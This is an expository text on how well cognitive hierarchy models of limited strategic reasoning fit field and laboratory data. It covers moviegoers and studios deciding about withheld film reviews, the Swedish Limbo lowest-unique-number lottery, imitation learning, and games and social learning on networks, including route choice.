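The comparison has a selection problem. Studios never withhold good films, so nobody knows how withholding would affect one. The withheld films also cost about $25 million less to make and were much more often horror or suspense films. Brown and colleagues therefore matched each withheld film with reviewed films that had looked about as likely to be withheld. Matching raised the estimated premium for the whole decade to between 36% and 53% on the same scale, but the estimate for 2000–2005 alone was negative and not statistically significant.

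Matching can't correct for something the researchers didn't measure, such as the quality of a film's trailer. An awful film with a brilliant trailer might do well and also be worth hiding from critics. A studio with such a film ought to spend more on advertising it, but among withheld films, unusually heavy advertising went with lower revenue. Two other patterns fit the idea that people overestimated these films. Fans who saw them rated them about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than reviewed films of similar quality. And according to an earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, the premium disappeared in Britain, in Mexico and in video rentals, where people usually chose after the American reviews had come out.

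The draft also cites Alan Mathios's study of salad dressing. Before American law required nutrition labels, most low-fat dressings listed their fat content, but only 15% of high-fat dressings did. Once labels became mandatory, the high-fat dressings lost about a fifth of their market share. Evidently, some shoppers had not realized that a missing label suggested a high fat content.

This evidence doesn't show that moviegoers reason in steps. Someone who reads reviews when she comes across them, and doesn't notice when there are none, would overrate withheld films in the same way. In the model, she is a step-zero player, although her problem is inattention. Brown and colleagues accept that many moviegoers probably don't know which films studios have withheld.

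### What two extra parameters buy

Brown and colleagues fitted the CH model with one τ for moviegoers and another for studios, much as Goldfarb and Xiao let τ differ between telephone companies. A shared τ would mostly describe the studios, because every release involves a studio's decision but only the few withheld films show what moviegoers infer.

In the equilibrium model, moviegoers expect a withheld film to have a quality of 0, and studios withhold films only through random error. The size of that error is fixed in advance. A studio that expects to lose $1 million by withholding a film still withholds it 27% of the time.

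| | 2000–2005 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 778 | 525 |
| τ for moviegoers (standard error) | 1.638 (9.9) | 0 (0) |
| τ for studios (standard error) | 100, the upper limit (13.2) | 5.02 (9.6) |
| Log-likelihood, equilibrium | −755.19 | −676.61 |
| Log-likelihood, CH | −752.49 | −664.08 |
| Premium, observed | 5.9% | 30.1% |
| Premium, equilibrium | −10.1% | −7.5% |
| Premium, CH | 10.5% | 17.7% |

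The two values of τ add 2.7 points of log-likelihood in 2000–2005 and 12.5 in 2006–2009. By the usual test, two extra parameters must add about 3 points to be significant, so the improvement is not significant in the first period but clearly is in the second.

Brown and colleagues put more weight on the premium. Equilibrium predicts the wrong sign in both periods, because in equilibrium moviegoers expect the worst possible film and stay away even from a merely bad one. The CH model predicts the right sign, which is a real success for 2006–2009 but a weak one for 2000–2005, when the observed premium is not significantly different from zero and its sign depends on the method.

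The estimate of 1.638 is close to the laboratory value of 1.5, but its standard error is 9.9. Brown and colleagues calculated the standard errors by re-estimating the model on 100 random resamples of the films. Since τ can't be negative, an error that large means some resamples gave very high values. The 43 withheld films in that period are too few to tell whether the audience was naive or highly sophisticated.

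The estimate for 2006–2009 is 0, which means that every moviegoer assumes average quality without any reasoning. Brown and colleagues suggest that this value may also reflect step-1 moviegoers, who they say behave identically to step-zero ones. That is true under the rule in their earlier draft, in which step-zero studios withhold films at random, but in the version they fitted, step-1 moviegoers infer a quality of 25 instead of 50. Withheld films averaged 24.5 in this period, so an audience made up entirely of step-1 moviegoers would have been almost exactly right.

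A τ of 0 also produces the largest premium the model allows, 17.7%. More than a third of the observed 30.1% premium must therefore come from something else, such as selection or an unmeasured advantage of these films.

The steps of reasoning contribute very little to this fit. For moviegoers, τ enters the revenue equation only through the average quality they infer, a single number between 0 and 50. Most of the gain comes from letting studios be wrong about that number. At τ = 5.02, a step-5 studio expects moviegoers to infer a quality of about 10, but the fitted moviegoers infer 50. Brown and colleagues also tried estimating one inferred quality for both sides in the equilibrium model. The best value for 2006–2009 was 9.1, which raised the log-likelihood by less than 3 points, and the model still predicted a negative premium. A model without a hierarchy, with one number for the quality moviegoers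 infer and another for the quality studios expect them to infer, would fit about as well as the CH model.

Studios may have had another reason to show bad films to critics. The earlier draft, which used 856 films released up to mid-2006, fitted a model in which studios overrate their own films but trust moviegoers to see through withholding. In the best fit, studios placed each film 28% of the way from its true quality to perfection. The log-likelihood of the studios' decisions was −175 with this optimism, −204 without it, and −166 under the cognitive hierarchy model. The draft estimated τ at 1.12 for moviegoers and 8.5 for studios, but any value from 2 to 4 fitted moviegoers about as well.

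### The lowest number that nobody else picks

A lottery is a cleaner test, because the rules fix the payoffs. On 29 January 2007 the Swedish state gambling company, Svenska Spel, launched a daily game called Limbo. Players paid 10 kronor, about a euro, to bet on a whole number from 1 to 99,999. Whoever picked the lowest number that nobody else chose won at least 100,000 kronor. Robert Östling, Joseph Tao-yi Wang, Eileen Chou and Colin Camerer analysed the first 49 days in *Testing Game Theory in the Field* (2011).

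The lowest number chosen by only one player wins, but other players want low numbers too. With three players and the numbers 1 to 3, in the equilibrium where everyone plays the same way, each player chooses 1 with probability 46%, and 2 and 3 with probability 27% each. A player who picks 1 wins if neither of the others does, which happens 0.54 × 0.54, or 29%, of the time. Picking 2 or picking 3 also wins 29% of the time, so no one can gain by changing.

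For a large game, let n be the average number of players and p_k the share who choose k. The chance of winning with k is

π(k) = e^(−np_k) × [1 − np_1 e^(−np_1)] × … × [1 − np_(k−1) e^(−np_(k−1))]

The first factor is the chance that nobody else picks k. Each bracket is the chance that a particular lower number is not picked by exactly one person. In equilibrium this product is the same for every number people use. With the Swedish average of 53,783 bets a day, each bet wins about once in 54,000, which requires about 11 people to bet on the number 1. The number of people betting on each higher number falls slowly at first, then drops sharply, and almost nobody should choose a number above 5,500.

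Players can't have worked out the equilibrium, and the CH model gives them a simpler problem. A step-1 player thinks everyone else's bets are spread evenly over 99,999 numbers, or about half a bet per number. On that belief, she would win about 58% of the time with 1 and about 40% with 2. If she responds exactly, she bets on 1, and so does every other step-1 player, which at τ = 1.5 would put 18,000 people on that number. Östling and colleagues therefore used the two-parameter version with noisy responses, which spreads the step-1 players over many low numbers. Players at higher steps look for less crowded numbers further up.

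### Seven weeks of bets

In the first week players did choose very low numbers too often. They also chose very high numbers too often and avoided round ones, according to an earlier paper on the same lottery, *Field and Lab Convergence in Poisson LUPI Games* (Wang and Östling). The table shows the bets by week. Its averages and medians come from *Learning by Similarity-weighted Imitation in Winner-takes-all Games* (Mohlin, Östling and Wang, 2018), and the rest comes from the online appendix to *Testing Game Theory in the Field* (Östling, Wang and colleagues). The last three rows give the share of bets that each theory accounts for. If a number received more bets than a theory predicts, the excess is not counted.

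| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number (equilibrium 2,595) | 4,512 | 2,963 | 2,479 | 2,294 | 2,396 | 2,718 | 2,484 |
| Median number (equilibrium 2,542) | 1,203 | 1,552 | 1,669 | 1,604 | 1,699 | 2,057 | 1,936 |
| Fitted τ | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Equilibrium | 49% | 61% | 67% | 67% | 70% | 76% | 76% |
| Equilibrium with n fitted | 54% | 69% | 74% | 78% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
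| CH with noise | 63% | 73% | 79% | 80% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The CH model fits the bets best in every week, and its lead is largest at the start. Its lead is much larger when measured by log-likelihood, at 20,000 points in the first week, but this measure again penalizes equilibrium for giving almost no probability to some numbers that people chose. Östling and colleagues call such comparisons unfair to equilibrium, which has no fitted parameters.

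A fairer comparison with the cognitive hierarchy (CH) model lets equilibrium players be wrong about how many people are playing. The best-fitting number of players is 22,319 in the first week, when there were 57,017 bets a day, and 41,549 in the last, when there were 47,907. With this one parameter, the equilibrium model closes most of the gap with the CH model by the sixth week. The CH model still explains the bets better in the first week, when a theory of first-time play should do well.

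The first-week τ of 1.8 is close to the laboratory value, but the estimate is not very reliable. Östling and colleagues searched a coarse grid of 50 values of τ and warn that they may have missed the best one. In an earlier version of the work, the first-week τ was 2.98. The first week also includes six days on which players already knew some results.

Lottery players could let a computer pick their number, and the company's records don't separate these bets from the others. In the first week the computer drew evenly from 1 to 15,000, which must have added to the excess of high numbers. After that it drew from 1 up to a limit set by the previous week's bets. Some of the early bets attributed to random players were therefore computer picks, and the change in the computer's range produced some of the later convergence automatically.

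### The laboratory version

Östling and colleagues removed these complications in a laboratory game at the University of California, Los Angeles. Players chose a number from 1 to 99 in each of 49 rounds, with an average of 26.9 players per round. The winner of each round got $7. After each round, players learned only the winning number.

They came close to equilibrium much faster than the lottery players. Their average choice was 8.6 in the first seven rounds and 5.2, the equilibrium average, in the next seven. With τ fixed at 1.5, the CH model with noise fit the first seven rounds better than equilibrium did, with a log-likelihood of −79 against −193, counting only choices up to 16. It also fit better in every later block of seven rounds except the sixth, where the log-likelihood was −65 for the CH model and −60 for equilibrium.

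Afterwards the players explained how they had chosen. Some tried to avoid numbers that others would think of. One mentally sang scales and typed whatever note they had reached. Players who said they had thought strategically about the others did not earn significantly more than the rest. Equilibrium implies this result, because in equilibrium every number in use has the same chance of winning.

### Learning by copying winners

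Taken literally, the weekly estimates mean that Swedish players went from about two steps of reasoning to more than six within six weeks. Mohlin and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that after each draw players become more likely to choose numbers near the winning one. A range of numbers that attracts too few bets wins more often than its share of bets, so copying winners draws players towards it and away from crowded ranges. This process can settle only at the equilibrium, though players don't need to know what that is or think about anyone else's reasoning.

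In the main version of the model, a win raises the appeal of numbers within about 2,000 of the winning one, with the nearest gaining most. The model fits the daily bets better than equilibrium does, with a squared error of 0.0044 against 0.0107. Part of that advantage comes from starting the model with people's first-day choices, since its error is 0.0083 if it starts from evenly spread choices. In the laboratory there was less learning left to explain, and the model and equilibrium had almost equal errors over all 49 rounds.

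Mohlin and colleagues designed their imitation model after seeing the lottery data, so they tested it on three new games in Taipei. One was a variant of Nagel's guessing game in which the equilibrium choice is 7. The share of players choosing 7 rose from 9% in round 1 to 62% in round 5 and 95% in round 10. The imitation model helped only in the first few rounds because people learned so quickly.

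A theory of first-time play can supply the starting point for such a process, and Brown and colleagues describe this as one of the CH model's original purposes. Refitting τ every week is a different use of the model, because the later values mainly measure how far play still is from equilibrium. A forecaster who took 6 as the Swedish players' depth of reasoning would make poor predictions for the first day of a new game.

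The feedback players get affects how quickly their starting point stops mattering. Lottery players could see the winning number on television every evening and copy it the next day. Moviegoers encounter a withheld film a few times a year, and a third of tickets go to people aged 12 to 24, so new audiences keep replacing those who have learned. Brown and colleagues suggest that this is why the premium survived, though they say they can't prove it. The studios, which see the revenue of every release, withheld three times as large a share of their films after 2005 as before, and their fitted τ fell from 100 to 5. Studios that learn how naive their audience is should act as though they expect less reasoning from it, so experience lowers τ in this market, whereas it raised τ in the lottery.

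## Games on networks

In a network game, each player's payoff or information depends only on the people she has links to. A Limbo player competed against every other player at once, but in many situations people deal with only a few others, as when a farmer looks at her neighbours' fields before choosing a crop. Those neighbours respond to neighbours of their own, so to predict them she needs beliefs about people she may never observe. The internet providers that chose between two modem standards were in a similar position, because each cared about its own competitors.

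Few researchers have fitted the CH model to human choices on networks, though a theory of how far people reason ought to be useful there. Many papers that apply the model to networks assume that it is right.

### Payoffs that depend on neighbours

*Networks in the laboratory* (Choi, Gallo and Kariv, 2015) describes a 1998 coordination experiment by Keser and colleagues. Each player chose either X or Y to play against both of her neighbours. X paid 80 against X and 60 against Y, while Y paid 90 against Y and 10 against X. She received the lower of her two payoffs. Some played in groups of three, where everyone was everyone else's neighbour, and others in circles of eight. Over repeated rounds the groups of three settled on Y, which is better for everybody, and the circles settled on X, which is safer.

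The CH model predicts no such difference. A step-1 player has two neighbours in either case. If they choose at random, X is worth 65 to her and Y is worth 30, so she picks X, and so does everyone at higher steps. These groups took time to settle, so the result doesn't refute a theory of first choices, but the model can't explain the network effect that the experiment studied.

A later experiment by Gallo and Yan is more encouraging. Their players chose how much effort to make, and effort paid more when neighbours also made an effort. In equilibrium, a player's effort depends on her neighbours' links, their neighbours' links, and so on through the whole network. In a network of 21 people, equilibrium predicted an effort of 38 for one group of players and 33 for two others. Players in one of the groups predicted to choose 33 had as many links as those predicted to choose 38, and players in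 the other had fewer. The number of links predicted these players' choices well, but the equilibrium measure of network position did not.

A step-1 player would also count her links, because she expects the same average effort from every neighbour. A player who never considered her neighbours' reasoning and assumed that more links call for more effort would do the same. On average, efforts in the irregular networks still converged to the equilibrium level.

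### One neighbour, several readings

Networks also affect what people know. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol stand in a line, in that order. A coin toss selects a red or a white urn, and each of them privately draws a ball that matches the urn's colour with probability two-thirds. In each round all three guess the urn, and then Ben sees both of the others' guesses while Ann and Carol see only his.

Ann draws red and guesses red. Ben guesses white, sees Ann's guess, and guesses white again. The table applies the CH formulas at τ = 1.5 to work out what Ann should guess in the third round, with step-zero players guessing at random in every round.

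| Ann's steps | What she makes of Ben's two guesses | Her confidence in red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, because she thinks he guesses at random | 67% |
| 2 | He probably drew white, but his guesses reveal nothing about Carol | 55% |
| 3 | He probably drew white, and Carol may have guessed white too | 51% |
| 4 | The same, with slightly more trust in both of them | just under 50% |
| Equilibrium | He drew white, and so did Carol | 33% |

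If Ann takes two steps, she thinks that Ben is either a random guesser or a step-1 player who ignores his neighbours, so she infers nothing about Carol's guess from his second one. If she takes three, she thinks Ben might have switched to red if Carol had also guessed red. In equilibrium she is certain that he would have, and concludes that two of the three balls were white. At τ = 1.5 the model predicts that 71% of people in Ann's position stay with red, and that only the 7% who take four or more steps switch through reasoning rather than at random.

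The readers would disagree even more if Ben changed his guess. If Ann is a step-2 player, she takes any change as proof that Ben is guessing at random, because step-1 players never change their guesses.

### Learning in three-person networks

Choi, Gale and Kariv (2012) ran an experiment much like this example. They varied who received private information and whether the network was a star, a circle or complete, meaning that everyone observes everyone. A rational model, in which people draw every available inference from the guesses they see, performed well overall when combined with quantal response equilibrium, which allows for mistakes. It did less well in some combinations of network and information, and individuals differed a good deal.

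Choi (2012), in *A cognitive hierarchy model of learning in networks*, sorted players into a hierarchy of types by how much information they use. The lowest type guesses at random, and the next uses only her private signal. The third also infers her neighbours' signals from their first guesses, and each higher type can use one more round of information. Choi estimated the share of each type for a range of networks and information structures, and found that the mixture reproduced the overall pattern of guesses quite well.

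The most common type, however, behaved almost like a fully rational player. The estimates are therefore good evidence that people differ in how far they reason, but weak evidence that most stop after a few steps. Few steps are needed with three people, since a player in the complete network who fully uses her neighbours' first guesses already has most of the available information. The shares of each type also changed with the network and the information structure, much as τ varies between matrix games.

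Choi's types describe only how much information a person can process, whereas a CH player's step also determines how limited she believes everyone else's reasoning to be.

### People who average

Most tests of learning on networks compare the rational model with a much simpler rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. Under this rule, people average their neighbours' latest opinions, or follow the majority if they see only yes-or-no answers. They treat every opinion as new information, so they count the same signal many times as it travels round the network.

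Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, placed 665 Indian villagers and 350 students at a university in Mexico City in networks of seven. Each person received a signal about which of two states was true and guessed the state, then saw her neighbours' guesses and guessed again over several rounds. Chandrasekhar and colleagues designed the networks so that the two theories would often make different predictions. The table gives the share of cases in which people acted in a way that fully rational players would not, according to the paper's theory.

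| Behaviour | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Staying with a wrong guess that her close-knit group has agreed on | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Not copying a neighbour who sees everything she sees and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Reacting to neighbours' new guesses after she has learned what most of the first signals were | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| Reacting to a neighbour who sees nothing that she doesn't | 93.1% | 61.4% |

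The second row is the least secure because Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, proved that copying is optimal under narrower conditions than the original paper stated. Some of those cases may therefore not have been mistakes.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues then fitted a mixture of averagers and rational players. They estimated the rational share at 10% among the villagers and 50% among the students, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points. They couldn't use quantal response equilibrium to allow for mistakes, as had been possible with three people. By their estimate, a calculation that takes 4.5 hours for three players would take about 377 million years for seven. Instead they stopped using the data at the point where someone made a guess that the model ruled out.

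Averaging was also common in other experiments. The survey by Choi, Gallo and Kariv describes a study by Grimm and Mengel with five networks of seven people. Where the two theories made different predictions, 80% to 98% of decisions followed averaging. *Learning in Canonical Networks*, by Choi, Goyal and colleagues, found that in larger networks, a group containing a few highly connected celebrities was more likely to keep a false consensus, which also fits averaging.

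These results support limited reasoning, but not the kind in the CH model. A step-1 player would ignore her neighbours' guesses, and a step-2 player would stop trusting a neighbour who changed his mind. The villagers instead followed their neighbours' changes nearly every time. The rational players in the mixture also differ from high-step CH players, because they know how common each type is and that others may be as rational as they are.

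One finding does point towards CH beliefs. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2025), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, report that people react too little to new information, even when everyone can see everyone else. In the example above, Ann also reacts too little at steps 1 to 3, because she thinks Ben's guesses are partly noise. But people who give too much weight to their own signal would behave the same way.

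### Choosing a road

A driver's travel time on a road network depends on how many others choose the same links, so, as in the entry game, she wants to avoid the options that others choose.

Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Hierarchy in Day-to-day Network Flow Dynamics*, fitted a version of the CH model to an online experiment in which 268 people chose among three routes once a day for 26 days. Step-0 drivers in this model expect yesterday's traffic to repeat, and some of them switch to routes that were faster, instead of choosing at random. Step-1 drivers predict these switches and respond to them, and step-2 drivers respond to a mixture of step-0 and step-1 drivers.

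The number of drivers on each route swung up and down for weeks. Models without prediction couldn't reproduce the swings, even when Shen and colleagues let three groups of drivers differ in how readily they switched. On six of the first 16 days, the previous day's second-fastest route gained more drivers than the fastest. That makes sense if some people expected a crowd on the fastest route, and more than a third of interviewed participants said they had reasoned this way.

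The table shows each model's lead in log-likelihood over a forecast that gives each route a one-third chance every day.

| Model | Days 1–9 | Days 1–16 | Days 1–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 only | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Steps 0 and 1 | 19 | 17 | 16 |
| Steps 0, 1 and 2 | 31 | 31 | 26 |
| Exact match to each day's traffic | 46 | 58 | 63 |

With three steps, the model captures about two thirds of the available gain in the first nine days and about two fifths over the whole period. Its lead does not grow in the last nine days. Shen and colleagues suggest that participants had by then given up on predicting one another and were choosing more or less at random.

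Each extra step improves the fit by a statistically significant amount, but Shen and colleagues estimate the parameters from the same days that the model then explains, and they compare it with a model of drivers who don't predict, not with equilibrium. The estimated shares also change sharply with the number of steps allowed. With two steps, 90% of drivers are at step 0 and 10% at step 1, an average of 0.1 steps. With three, 31% are at step 0, 5% at step 1 and 64% at step 2, and the average rises to 1.33. The three-step shares don't resemble any Poisson distribution, and it is hard to read either set as a measurement of how deeply these drivers think.

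The model also allows drivers to keep making the same mistake indefinitely. Suppose there are two roads, with all the step-zero drivers on the faster one and all the step-1 drivers on the slower one. The step-1 drivers expect many others to switch to the faster road, so they stay off it. That doesn't happen, but they expect it again the next day. This is possible only if they greatly overestimate how readily others switch, but the model gives them no way to learn that they are wrong. It also gives small Texas electricity producers no way to learn from their mistakes, though their mistakes did persist in practice.

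Unexpected switching has other explanations. *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I* (2023) reports on 312 people who chose repeatedly among parallel routes in eight scenarios. Three patterns in their switching didn't fit the standard models. A model that added two habits, a reluctance to leave certain routes and a liking for others, accounted for these patterns and reproduced several data sets without assuming any reasoning about other drivers. Noussair and Qiao (2025), in *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency*, use models of learning from experience to analyse a two-route experiment.

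A more direct test is to see whether people avoid the road that was less crowded last time. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) tested this with two identical roads, on which travel time rises from 20 when a road is empty to 100 when everyone takes it. People took the road that had been less crowded, like the step-zero drivers of Shen and colleagues, while the AI agents avoided it, like step-1 drivers. So the strategic avoidance that Shen and colleagues saw among some of their participants may not be typical of human drivers, although avoidance is harder to tell from habit when there are three routes.

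### Papers that assume the model

Engineers also use the hierarchy to design systems whose parts must anticipate one another. *Cognitive Hierarchy Theory for Distributed Resource Allocation in the Internet of Things* (2017) assigns more steps of reasoning to connected devices with more computing power, so simple sensors take few. *Cloud Radio Access meets Heterogeneous Small Cell Networks* (2016) applies the Poisson version to radio base stations that must choose how strongly to transmit. It changes the beliefs so that each station also allows for others at its own step, which lets low-powered stations transmit less cautiously than in equilibrium. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) lists similar uses of the level-k model in cars, aircraft and the security of computer-controlled equipment.

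These papers may lead to better networks, but they are not evidence about people, because an engineer decides how many steps a base station takes. Theoretical work isn't evidence about people either, because it assumes limited reasoning and derives the consequences. Li and Tan (2021), in *Cognitively-constrained learning from neighbors*, work out how people with finite depths of reasoning would learn from one another, and *The Architecture of Illusion* (2026) explores how a player's position in a network could distort her beliefs about the reasoning of others.

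*Uncertain Congestion Games with Assorted Human Agent Populations* (2012) computes advice for crowds in which some people follow a recommended plan and others follow it only partly or not at all. It describes those people with a cognitive hierarchy model that includes noisy responses, citing the model's good fit to earlier experiments. Whether the advice would work depends on that fit carrying over from laboratory games to moving crowds.
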